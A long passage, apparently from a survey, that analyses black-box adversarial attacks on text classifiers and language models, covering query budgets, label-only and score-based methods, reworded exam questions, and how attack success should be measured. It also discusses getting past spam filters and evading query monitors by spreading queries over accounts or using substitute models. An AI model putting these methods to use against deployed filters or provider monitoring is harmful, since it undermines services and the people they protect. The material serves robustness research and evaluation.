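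Ranking the words, including one query for the original text, takes 21 of the 53 queries for the short review and 301 of the 381 for the long one. A budget of 100 queries is more than enough for the short review, but on the long one the program would run out after deleting 99 of the 300 words, before trying any replacements.

Replacements can take far more queries than in these examples. At TextFooler's limit of 50 candidates per word, trying 4 words would bring the total for the short review to 221 queries. Replacements probably took most of the queries in practice, judging by the averages Lv and colleagues measured against BERT. Ranking would account for only about 21 of the 145 queries on short reviews, which average 20 words, and about 216 of the 694 on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words.

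### Saving queries when the attacker sees scores

An attacker can remove n from the formula by ranking the words in advance, without querying the target. The 300-word review would then take 81 queries instead of 381, and the 20-word review 33 instead of 53. Lv and colleagues describe an earlier attack, E2A, that does this by training a separate model on texts from a similar field to predict which words matter. The risk is that words that matter to one model may matter less to another.

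Testing words in groups also reduces the number of queries needed to rank them. An attacker could divide the 300-word review into 20 blocks of 15 words and delete one block at a time, then delete words singly only in the two most influential blocks. That takes 50 deletions instead of 300 and brings the total to 131 queries. But deleting a block that contains both strong praise and strong criticism may barely change the score, because the two effects cancel out, and the attacker would then miss both.

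BufferSearch saves model calls by using the results of earlier attacks to reduce the number of candidates it tests for each word. Each time the program replaces a word, it records how far the replacement lowered the target's confidence in the correct label. When the same word turns up in a later text, the program ranks the replacements it has already tried by their average effect. It takes the one about 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark and keeps only the candidates whose effect a statistical test finds to be larger. If "terrific" has repeatedly lowered confidence more than "marvellous" as a replacement for "wonderful", the program can stop testing "marvellous".

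Across three datasets and three kinds of target model, this saved an average of 32.6% of TextFooler's queries. The attack was only slightly less effective, with BERT's accuracy after attack at 10.5% instead of 9.5% on short reviews and 11.7% instead of 11.2% on IMDB. The program builds its record during the attacks, so the reported averages include the queries made while it was learning.

The saving against BERT was 40% on short reviews and 28% on the longer IMDB reviews. This fits the formula, because BufferSearch still deletes each word in turn to rank the words. In the earlier examples, cutting the candidates from 8 to 3 saves 38% of the queries for the 20-word review (from 53 to 33) but only 13% for the 300-word one (from 381 to 331). For long texts, an attacker can save more by using fewer queries for ranking than by testing fewer candidates.

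### Saving queries with labels alone

Most label-only attacks start from random synonyms that already cause the error, so extra queries help them in a different way than they help an attack that sees scores. Guo and colleagues set three query limits for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler usually needs, and counted the queries used for the random start. The table gives their results against BERT on short film reviews.

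| | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler (sees scores) | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| Success rate, label-only attacks | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Words changed, HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| Words changed, LBA | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

The label-only attacks have the same success rate because they all use the same random start, which determines whether they find an error. More queries let TextFooler succeed more often, whereas HQA-Attack needs them to repair its text. LBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, changes about the same share of words with 50 queries as HQA-Attack does with 150.

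LBA saves queries by deciding on the attacker's machine whether a new version of the text is worth sending. It estimates the version's quality from similarity, fluency and the number of changed words, none of which requires the target. It then multiplies this by an estimate of how likely the change is to preserve the error, which it bases on the answers it has already paid for:

A(j) = exp(f(j)) / Σₜ exp(f(t))

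Here f(j) is the number of times a change at position j has appeared in texts that fooled the target. If three positions have counts of 2, 1 and 0, their scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the program is much more likely to test a new synonym at the first position than at the third. It makes the final choice partly at random, so low-scoring positions may still be tested.

Guo and colleagues measured the value of this record by running the attack on short film reviews with and without it. The share of submitted versions that fooled BERT rose from 21.8% without the record to 28.8% with it. Most queries still fail, but the attack gets about a third more usable texts from the same number of queries.

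Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, work in the opposite direction. Their program starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that holds the label in place. It scores a group S by the probability that the target's answer stays the same when the words in S are left alone and other words are changed:

p_S = P(F(z) = F(x)), where z is a randomly altered copy of x that keeps every word in S

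In one example, the text is "shaping one great character interaction throughline". Keeping "great" alone does not preserve the label often enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" does, so these two words become the group. The program then replaces them with synonyms, and moves on to other words if it has queries left.

Estimating p_S takes many queries, since each altered copy yields only one label. The program treats the choice between groups as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best. It concentrates its queries on the groups whose ranking is still in doubt. It also makes a few random changes to each text at the start and abandons the text if its label rarely changes, so that it doesn't use up the whole query budget.

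The search for the group still takes many queries. In the preprint, Liang and colleagues let it use up to 80% of the query budget and draw five altered copies for an initial estimate. With a budget of 100 queries, that leaves as few as 20 for replacements. If the program drew five separate copies for every word, a 20-word sentence would need 100 queries in the first round, more than the 80 available. The published paper describes this step as "relatively query-intensive".

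With 100 queries per text, the attack's success rate against BERT ranged from 9.7% on Yelp reviews to 47.5% on short film reviews. It did best of eight label-only attacks on three of five datasets, tied with HyGloadAttack on Yelp, and did worse than it on Amazon reviews (15.5% against 16.3%). On the SNLI entailment dataset it succeeded on 25.8% of texts, hardly more than HyGloadAttack's 25.5%. When the target model answered questions about a passage, the attack had the highest success rate, 48.3%, but used 165 queries on average. LimeAttack, which ranks words individually, reached 43.2% with 126 queries.

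Liang and colleagues also replaced the chosen group with a random one. Against an older neural network, the attack's success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on short film reviews. Choosing the group therefore helps, but most of the successes did not depend on it.

One reason may be that a word is sometimes enough to keep a label even though replacing it would not change the label. In the earlier review with "a wonderful cast and a moving ending", either "wonderful" or "moving" might be enough for a positive label, whatever happens to the rest of the text. Replacing only one of them would then leave the label positive.

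The two papers on label-only attacks also show that a success rate under a query budget is hard to interpret without the limit on edits. Both tested LeapAttack against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries per text. Liang and colleagues report a success rate of 37.6%, with 5.0% of the words changed on average, while Guo and colleagues report 93.6%, with 17.0% changed. Liang and colleagues rule out texts with too many changed words, but Guo and colleagues would have counted those texts as successes.

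### Why one attack reports 13 queries and another 1,287

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further than BufferSearch in learning from earlier attacks, by training the attack program before using it on the target texts. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. Here the action is replacing words, and the reward is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label. The program is a version of BERT in which training adjusts only 0.6 million of the 109.5 million parameters.

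The trained program ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 candidates at each of up to three positions. Chen and colleagues tested it against a BERT classifier on the sentence pairs in SNLI, letting it change only the second sentence of each pair.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Similarity | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Scores | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |
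| RL-ATTACK without training | Scores | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 5.73% | 16 | 0.40 | 12.4% |
| TextFooler | Scores | 4.00% | 60 | 0.45 | 18.5% |
| Four label-only attacks | Labels | 1.30% | 1,000 | 0.35–0.54 | 15.9–19.9% |

Chen and colleagues warn that the label-only results "should not be read as a fair like-for-like comparison", because those attacks see no probabilities and have much larger budgets. The attacks also spend most of their 1,000 calls improving the text, and may well have found their first error much earlier. All four label-only attacks have the same accuracy after attack, probably because they share a random start, as they do in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. The difference between 2.03% and 1.30% is little more than one standard error, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.54 points for their attack.

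The untrained version achieves most of the saving over TextFooler, needing 18 queries compared with TextFooler's 60. Training lowers the number to 13. It has a clearer effect on success, reducing the target's accuracy from 5.73% to 2.03%. On one of two further entailment tests, the trained version used 15 queries and the untrained one used 14.

A total of 13 queries is possible only because the sentences are short. If the second sentence has eight words, sending the original and then each version with one word deleted takes nine queries, which leaves about four for testing replacements. The same program would need 301 queries just to rank the words of a 300-word review.

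The count also leaves out queries made during training. Chen and colleagues say these are not a heavy concern because they train against cheap models offline. In this experiment, however, the program trained on the answers of the same BERT classifier that it later attacked. An attacker facing a hosted model would have to pay for those answers or train on a substitute. SNLI has about 570,000 training examples. If training took just one query for each, the attack would have to save 47 queries on each of about 12,100 texts before it used fewer queries overall than TextFooler.

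Using few queries does not guarantee good text either. A similarity of 0.65 is low, and in the final settings the reward for similarity had a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly require correct grammar. In one of their examples, the program replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", producing "peopleg".

An attack that starts without training can need far more queries, even with access to the model's scores. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a commercial model that answers a question about a text by giving a probability for each possible answer. Its program leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of at most 32 tokens at the end. In each round, it makes 64 new strings from the 16 best found so far by adding, removing, replacing or moving words, then queries Jev to find which strings most reduce the probability of the correct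 answer.

The experiment consisted of 28 searches on nine emails, in which Jev had to decide whether the email mentioned a machine learning course. Eleven searches succeeded, after a median of 1,287 queries. The other 17 reached the limit of 2,000, so the median over all 28 searches is 2,000. The failures used 34,000 queries and at least six of the successes used 1,287 or more, which gives an average of at least 3,790 queries per success. The success rate of 39% is also uncertain, since several searches attacked the same email.

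The two attacks worked under different conditions, so the gap between 13 and 1,287 model calls does not show that Jev is a hundred times harder to fool than BERT. The SNLI attack could replace the words the answer depended on, whereas the attack on Jev had to leave every word of the email in place and add a string that did not mention the subject of the question. The SNLI program had also learned in advance which replacements work, while each search on an email started from one of six short texts.

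Jev's answers vary slightly when it receives the same text twice, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. A score can therefore cross 0.5 by chance. When a new string seemed to work, the program sent it three more times and accepted it only if at least two of the three answers were wrong. The limit of 2,000 applies to the strings the program evaluates, so these repeats may not count toward it. Each request also asked Jev four differently worded questions, so a stricter count might treat it as four queries.

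Liu and colleagues also searched for strings that would work on many texts. They tested up to 5,000 strings on ten documents each, so the search could take up to 50,000 queries. Without further search, the resulting strings, one for each of nine datasets, changed Jev's answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%). One of them also changed 90–100% of the answers on five other datasets, where Jev was answering different questions. An attacker who reuses a string on thousands of texts therefore needs few search queries per text, which an average taken over the search alone would not show.

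### What theory proves about the number of queries

Lowd and Meek's guarantees on how many queries a spammer needs depend on the filter being linear. Modern language models are not linear, and without some assumption about how the target behaves, no useful guarantee is possible.

A 20-word text with eight possible replacements for each word has 9²⁰ possible versions, or about 12 billion billion, including the original. If only one version causes an error and the model's answers to the others give no hint of which it is, no search can do better than trying them one by one, which on average means trying half of them.

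At the other extreme, suppose each replacement changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. The attacker could then measure each replacement separately and add up the effects. Finding the best combination would take 161 queries, one for the original and one for each of the 160 replacements. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, because words affect one another but usually not in a completely unpredictable way. Greedy search works as well as it does because the effects of separate replacements often roughly add up.

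Some papers offer guarantees for their own methods, but these don't limit the number of queries needed to cause an error. For BufferSearch, Lv and colleagues show that the program tests at most 30% of the usual candidates for a word it has seen before. This limits how many candidates it tests for each such word, but not how many words it will need to change. The sampling method behind LBA is guaranteed to produce samples that eventually follow the intended distribution, but this is little help in predicting what happens within 50 queries.

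Liang and colleagues cite a result on how well their bandit method chooses among groups of words:

P(p_S ≥ p_S* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the chosen group S is within ε of the score of the best group, S*. The preprint gives the settings as ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so the guarantee is only that the program has at least a 15% chance of choosing a group whose score is within 0.9 of the best. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, almost any choice would satisfy this. The evidence that the method saves queries therefore has to come from the experiments.

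### Why queries are scarce

Query prices and the risk of exposure matter more or less depending on the service and on how many texts the attacker wants to change.

Price is sometimes a weak limit. Liu and colleagues paid about $0.10 for a search of 2,000 queries on one email with Jev, a trivial amount for an attacker who cares about a single message. At the same price per query, 2,000 queries on each of a million messages would cost $100,000, while 13 on each would cost $650. Saving queries therefore matters most to attackers who work in bulk, and only they can spread the cost of training over many texts.

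A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make in a given time. If a service allowed 60 queries a minute, the greedy search would take under a minute on the 20-word review and just over six minutes on the 300-word review, and a TextFooler attack with 1,134 queries would take about 19 minutes. Such a limit slows an attack without preventing it, but a cap of 100 queries a day would rule out many of the attacks described here unless the attacker had several accounts. Jev evidently allowed a fast pace, since Liu and colleagues completed 2,000 queries in 1.5 to 2.6 minutes by sending several at once, or roughly 770 to 1,330 a minute.

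Providers can also ban accounts. Chen and colleagues say they left out the most advanced commercial models because automatic bans could end an experiment after even a handful of prompts that break the rules. They do not measure how often bans happen, and their explanation concerns requests for forbidden content. Someone who submits slightly different versions of a film review breaks no such rule, so a provider would have to notice the pattern of queries rather than the content of any one.

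A greedy search sends many near-copies of the same text. Of the 53 queries in the first example, 20 are the same review with a different word missing, and 32 are the same review with different synonyms. A monitor could store each account's recent texts and raise an alarm when too many are nearly identical. But ordinary users also send near-copies, for example when they revise a draft or fill in a template, so a strict monitor would raise false alarms. An attacker might avoid the alarm by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing them with unrelated texts. Preparing the attack on a substitute model avoids most of the suspicious queries.

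Lv and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, give the risk of detection as a reason to save queries, but neither group tests its attack against a monitor. Their experiments therefore can't show whether cutting the average from 694 queries to 502 would make a service less likely to notice the attack.

A plain count also treats all queries as equally risky, though they may not be. When a spammer tests a filter, each blocked message adds to the evidence against the account, while a message that gets through looks like any other. When LBA attacked film reviews, about 71% of the versions it sent failed to fool the model. If the same rate held for spam, a search of 100 queries would leave about 71 blocked messages on the account's record. A method that used more queries but had fewer of them blocked could be safer for the attacker, even though it would look worse in a table of average queries.

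## Induced errors: what counts as a successful attack

The average number of queries per success depends on which outcomes a researcher counts as successes. An attack induces an error when the target model answers the original text correctly, answers the altered text incorrectly, and would not have made the mistake without the alteration. If y is the correct answer to the original text x, and y′ is the correct answer to the altered text x′, the model's answers must satisfy

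F(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y′

Most attacks are meant to keep the correct answer the same, so that y′ = y, but they often change it, so the definition needs both symbols. The table applies the definition to an invented film review that was positive before the attack.

| Answer to original | Answer to altered text | Correct answer to altered text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Positive | Induced error |
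| Positive | Negative | Negative | Correct response to a changed meaning |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Error from before the attack |
| Negative | Positive | Positive | Mistake that the attack corrected |
| Positive | Positive | Negative | Induced error, although the answer stayed the same |

A rule that counts every changed answer as a success would get three of these cases wrong. It would include the case where the edit changed the text's meaning and the model answered the new text correctly, and the case where the edit turned a wrong answer into a right one. It would miss the last case, where the edit reverses the review's verdict but the classifier's answer stays the same.

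In fact checking, an attack can cause an error without changing the system's answer. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, tested six systems that compare claims with Wikipedia. One claim was "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is false because he produced the film. Adding "not" makes the claim true, so a system that overlooks the "not" and still rejects the claim is now wrong. The edit breaks the requirement to keep the meaning, but it is a fair test as long as the researchers update the correct answer, as Thorne and colleagues did.

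Some benchmarks count every changed answer. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, which tests attacks on classifiers that look for propaganda, rumours, false claims and heavily partisan news. In one of its two settings, an attack succeeds whenever the classifier's answer changes, even if the first answer was wrong. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that such a change may not help a malicious user whose text the classifier had already let through. Their other setting includes only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged.

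### Targeted and untargeted errors

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer. When there are only two labels, each text has only one wrong answer, so the two kinds of attack are the same for any single text. The distinction still matters for a collection of texts. A spammer gains when the filter accepts spam but not when it blocks a genuine message, so a success rate that combines both errors is a poor measure of the spammer's chances.

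With more labels, the untargeted and targeted success rates can differ widely. Suppose an attack makes a news classifier mislabel 72 of the 90 stories it had labeled correctly, and 27 of the 72 get the attacker's target label, Sport. The untargeted success rate is 80% and the targeted rate is 30%.

### Which inputs go into the rate

Suppose a target model answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack makes it get 72 of those 90 wrong. The attack success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The model still answers 18 of the 100 inputs correctly, so its accuracy after attack is 18%. If human judges find that the attack changed the meaning of 36 of the 72 texts, the other 36 are valid, and the valid success rate is 36/90, or 40%. A loss this large is realistic, since the readers who checked AdvGLUE rejected at least half of the examples they labelled.

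Of the 72 apparent successes, 36 (50%) are valid texts, but this percentage measures the quality of the attack's output, not how often the attack works. If only valid texts count, the model's accuracy after attack is 54%. That figure may overstate the model's robustness, because the attack stopped searching when it found a text that seemed to work, and a longer search might have found a valid one.

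The 10 inputs that the model originally got wrong can also distort the result. Suppose the attack alters them too, and the model then answers six of them correctly. Accuracy after the attack rises to 24%, and a success rate calculated from the two accuracies falls to (90 − 24)/90, or 73%, although the attack still broke 80% of the correct answers. Counting changed answers would give at least 78 out of 100. A researcher needs a record of what happened to each input to avoid this confusion.

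Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measure attack success only on texts that the model answers correctly before any edit, "so the starting rate is zero by construction". They applied 81 scripted edits to 566 texts to attack Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several named options. For targeted attacks they report the share of initially correct texts on which the attacker's option comes first, and for untargeted attacks the share of correct answers lost. An attack therefore gets no credit for an existing mistake, even if the model had already picked the attacker's option.

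Under this rule, the set of texts to attack may differ between models. The released version of Laya answered 74.7% of the unaltered texts correctly and a fine-tuned version 87.1%, which leaves about 423 texts to attack for the first and 493 for the second. The extra 70 or so are probably harder on average, so the fine-tuned version may look easier to attack than it would on the same texts. Restricting the comparison to texts that both models answer correctly would solve this. To avoid a related problem when testing defences, Khan and P score the defended model on the same texts as the undefended one, so any mistakes the defence introduces count against it.

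A starting rate of zero also doesn't show what caused the later errors. When Khan and P added neutral boilerplate, such as a note that a mailing address had not changed, the released version of Laya lost 18.6% of its correct answers. They list this as an attack, but it can also serve as a baseline. If the model loses 20% of its correct answers when a sentence with a particular message is added, the message itself may contribute very little to that loss.

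### Errors that would have happened anyway

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong answer the next time. One right answer to the original and one wrong answer to the altered text are then weak evidence that the alteration made the difference. For such a model, it is better to measure how much the alteration raises the probability of an error:

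Δ = P(F(x′) ≠ y′) − P(F(x) ≠ y)

A researcher estimates the baseline, the second term, by sending the unaltered text many times and counting the wrong answers. If a model gets the original question wrong in 3 of 30 runs and the altered one wrong in 18 of 30, the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 60%, an increase of 50 percentage points.

The baseline grows with the number of tries. If each run has probability p of an error and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one error in K runs is

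1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each harmless rewording of a question independently has a 2% chance of seeming to work, an attacker who tests 50 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. Before counting the chosen text as a success, a researcher should run it again, as Liu and colleagues did in their attack on Jev, and ignore the run that led to its selection.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline of this kind. Its attack, also called SECA, rewords multiple-choice exam questions to make a language model choose a wrong option. In one example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" became "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", and the target model answered 8. One language model proposes rewordings, and another judges whether they are equivalent to the original. Among the equivalent ones, the program keeps those that most raise the target's probability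 for the most likely wrong option, so the attacker needs score access.

The search targets one wrong option, but an attack succeeds if the target model chooses any wrong option and its explanation also contains a false or unfaithful statement. The test used 347 questions for which every target model had given the correct option its highest probability. The models then sampled their answers at random, so they still sometimes chose a wrong option for the original wording. The table gives the share of questions with at least one such error, as a simple average over 16 subjects.

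| Target model | Original, 1 try | SECA, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | SECA, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |

SECA's 81% success rate on Llama-3-3B would be misleading without the baseline, because asking the original question 30 times produced an error on 47% of the questions. With one try, SECA's rewordings caused about five times as many errors as the originals, but with 30 tries they caused fewer than twice as many. For the two GPT models, the baseline is close to zero, so the rewording accounts for nearly all the errors.

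If every question had the same 4% chance of an error, 30 tries at each would produce at least one error on about 70% of the questions. The actual figure for Llama-3-3B is lower because the errors cluster on certain questions. A single average error rate therefore can't replace a baseline for each question.

Liang and colleagues report that SECA's rewordings always stayed equivalent to the original, but they measured this with the same language model that had filtered the rewordings. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 77% and 68% of the model's approvals. If the same shares applied to the successful attacks, the 81% success rate on Llama-3-3B would fall to between 55% and 63%, not far above the baseline of 47%. The 28% on GPT-4o-Mini would fall to between 19% and 21%, still well above the baseline of 1%. This correction is slightly too large, because some questions would have produced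 an error by chance even with a valid rewording.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeated identical tests of language models on reasoning tasks, reports that results varied even under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. It adds that most providers either don't let users fix the random seed or don't keep answers constant when their infrastructure changes. Sharma and colleagues used greedy decoding in their attacks on question answering to guarantee that any difference came from the reworded questions, so a few of the errors they attribute to rewording may be random.

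A few runs per question can be enough to estimate an average baseline. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated the variation between runs from the variation between problems on a benchmark of programming tasks. Two or three runs of each problem were enough to estimate both. Repetition could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of problems. Adding questions therefore usually improves an estimate of the overall rate more than adding runs does, but deciding whether a particular rewording caused an error takes many runs of that question.

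### Free answers

When a model answers in its own words, someone or something has to judge which answers are wrong, and that depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues had a language model judge whether each reply was faithful to the supplied passage. In FaithEval, one of their datasets, the passage is deliberately false. The task is to use the passage, so a faithful reply repeats the falsehood, and a model that answers from its own knowledge makes an error.

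They also counted a reply as unfaithful if the model hedged or declined to answer, which happened in about 23% of the successful black-box attacks. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model chooses a wrong option and gives a faulty explanation, so a refusal would not count. The two success rates therefore measure different things. An attacker who wants a customer-service program to stop helping people would count refusals, while one who wants it to state something false would not.

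Two people checked the judge's verdicts on a sample of 150. Their agreement with the judge, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 and 0.86 on faithfulness but only 0.68 and 0.64 on equivalence. It is therefore less certain that a rewording is valid than that the answer contains an error.

The wording of the judge's instructions adds further uncertainty. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrases of such instructions and found that no feature of the wording, such as giving the judge a role, consistently made different models agree more. A researcher therefore can't rely on one style of instruction, but could score the same replies under several wordings and report the range of results.

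### Rankings and scores

Some language models score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever finds documents that match a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates replies so that developers can train another model to write better ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, argue that errors are easier to define for these models than for free answers, because the test is whether the wrong text outscores the right one. If d⁺ is a relevant document and d⁻ an irrelevant one, an attack that alters d⁻ induces a ranking error when

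s(q, d⁻) < s(q, d⁺) and s(q, d⁻′) > s(q, d⁺)

Here s(q, d) is the score the model gives document d for query q, and d⁻′ is the altered document. For a reward model, q is the prompt, and people have already chosen one reply (d⁺) over the other.

Tamber and colleagues use a stricter rule for retrievers and rerankers, counting an attack as successful only if the altered passage ranks first. Their rule is much looser for attacks that insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred reply. Any rise in the score of that passage or reply counts as a success, so a rise of 0.001 would count even if it left the ranking unchanged. The success rates of the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable.

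In SentAttack, Wei and colleagues promote a document by attaching a second one to it. They count the attack as successful if it moves the promoted document from outside the top K results into them, and note that real systems often pass on only 5 to 10 documents. Earlier attacks on retrievers had often used K = 1,000. Under that rule, moving a document from 5,000th place to 800th would count as a success even though no one would see the document.

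Showing that the correct answer stayed the same is also harder. If the attached document answers the query, the combined document is partly relevant, and a retriever that ranks it higher has not clearly made an error. A program that changes an irrelevant passage word by word may also make it relevant. To rule this out, someone would have to judge the relevance of the altered text.

### Scoring all the requirements together

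A complete score must account for meaning and fluency as well as the error. The simplest rule sets a threshold for each requirement and counts an attack as successful only if the text passes them all. This fits the formal statement of the threat model, including the query budget, but it treats a text just below a threshold as a complete failure and one just above it as a full success.

A weighted sum gives partial credit. If the error counts as 1 or 0, and meaning and fluency each have a score from 0 to 1, the total with equal weights is

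S = (error + meaning + fluency) / 3

This formula can score a failed attack above a successful one. A program that returns the original text unchanged scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, while one that causes an error with a meaning score of 0.5 and a fluency score of 0.4 gets only 0.63. The formula should therefore give zero to any text that fails to cause an error. Even then, a high fluency score can offset a low meaning score.

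Multiplying the scores is stricter, because a score near zero on any requirement brings the product close to zero. The next table compares two invented attacks on 100 texts that the model originally answered correctly. Attack A causes 80 errors, each with a meaning score of 0.6 and a fluency score of 0.8. Attack B causes 50 errors, each scoring 0.95 on both. Failed attempts score zero.

| Scoring rule | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
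|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Meaning and fluency both at least 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Meaning and fluency both at least 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.48 | A |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.45 | B |

The ranking of the two attacks depends on the rule. Under the pass-or-fail rule, it also changes when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results could make either attack rank higher.

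BODEGA uses a product so that its designers don't have to choose a threshold:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it did not. A program called BLEURT estimates semantic similarity from 0 to 1, sentence by sentence. Character similarity is

1 − lev(x, x′) / max(|x|, |x′|)

where lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and |x| is the length of the text in characters. The score for an attack is the average over all texts.

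In an example from Przybyła and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda, with 94.8% certainty. After an attack changed "Despite" to "Given", the classifier labelled the sentence free of propaganda. The change takes 6 edits in a sentence of 131 characters, so the character similarity is about 0.95. If BLEURT gave a semantic similarity of 0.80, the BODEGA score would be about 0.76. The sentence is still propaganda, but "Given" turns a contrast into a reason, which changes the meaning more than the character similarity reflects.

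Real attacks swap places under this rule as well. These are the averages for partisan news over four target models.

| Attack | What it changes | Confusion | Semantic | Character | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SCPN | Whole text | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| TextFooler | Words | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

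SCPN ranks second and DeepWordBug last when attacks are judged only by how often they change the model's answer. SCPN drops to last place when they are ranked by BODEGA score, because its paraphrases of long articles have almost nothing in common with the originals.

However, the character term makes BODEGA favour small edits over good rewriting. A faithful paraphrase with a semantic similarity of 0.95 and a character similarity of 0.40 would score only 0.38, less than a clumsy synonym swap with scores of 0.60 and 0.97. BODEGA has no term for fluency, and it records queries separately. An average of 0.25 can mean that a quarter of the attacks were nearly perfect or that all of them were poor, so the separate scores are worth reading as well, as *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) recommends.

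Przybyła and colleagues inspected the 20 texts with the highest BODEGA scores from one attack on each of the four tasks. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those 14 were rumours, where changing one or two words in the first post can alter what a whole thread is about. The share of texts with such changes is probably higher among all successful attacks, since those include texts with lower scores.

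Thorne and colleagues' measure, potency, is also a product: the average error rate of the attacked systems times the share of altered claims that are grammatical and correctly labeled. But here people judge validity, using a sample of about 100 claims per attack.

| Attack | Error rate | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
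| Best set of automatic rules | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| No alteration | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

The paraphrasing attack caused the most errors of all the methods tested but had the lowest potency once validity was taken into account. Only the hand-written rules had higher potency than the baseline of unaltered claims. That baseline had a potency of 43.5% even though nothing was attacked, a weakness in the measure that arises because it counts errors the systems were already making.

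Multiplying two averages can also mislead when invalid texts are more likely to cause errors. In the example with 90 attacked inputs, suppose that all 18 failed attempts kept the meaning. Then 54 of the 90 altered texts are valid, or 60%, and the error rate is 80%, so the potency is 48%. But the true share of valid successes is 40%, or 36 of 90. BODEGA avoids this problem by multiplying the scores for each text before averaging.

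### How often reworded questions cause errors

Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA for attackers who see only the model's replies, and tested it on commercial models from 2025. They measured the success rate on questions that the model had first answered faithfully, and counted an attack as a success only if it passed the equivalence check.

| Target model | FaithEval: faithful before | FaithEval: faithful after | FaithEval: success | FailSafeQA: success | ANAH-v2: success |
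|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 72% | 22% | 70% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5 chat | 92% | 38% | 57% | 16% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-5 nano | 84% | 42% | 52% | 25% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 47% | 16% | 14% |

The reported 50% loss of faithfulness for GPT-5 mini is a fall of 50 percentage points, from 72% to 22%, which corresponds to a success rate of 70%. Success rates are highest on FaithEval, where the false passages conflict with what the models learned in training. On ANAH-v2, which has shorter passages and easier questions, most attacks failed against most models.

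The score for faithfulness after the attack can understate a model's faithfulness, because every rewording that fails the equivalence check lowers it. In one attack on ANAH-v2, MiniMax M2.1 answered every original question faithfully and 18% of the attacks succeeded, but its score after the attack was 80% instead of 82%. The missing 2% must be rewordings that changed the question, which is the attacker's error.

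Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger models that reason before answering would fail in the same way. They found no general link between a model's size and the success rate.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy on the original questions of six benchmarks with accuracy on 1,000 random samples of paraphrases, which were not selected for their effect on the models. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better with the original wording, though the trend was not statistically significant. This is possibly because the models had seen the older questions in training. If so, an error on a paraphrase is better evidence that the model had memorised the answer to the original question than that the new wording misled it.

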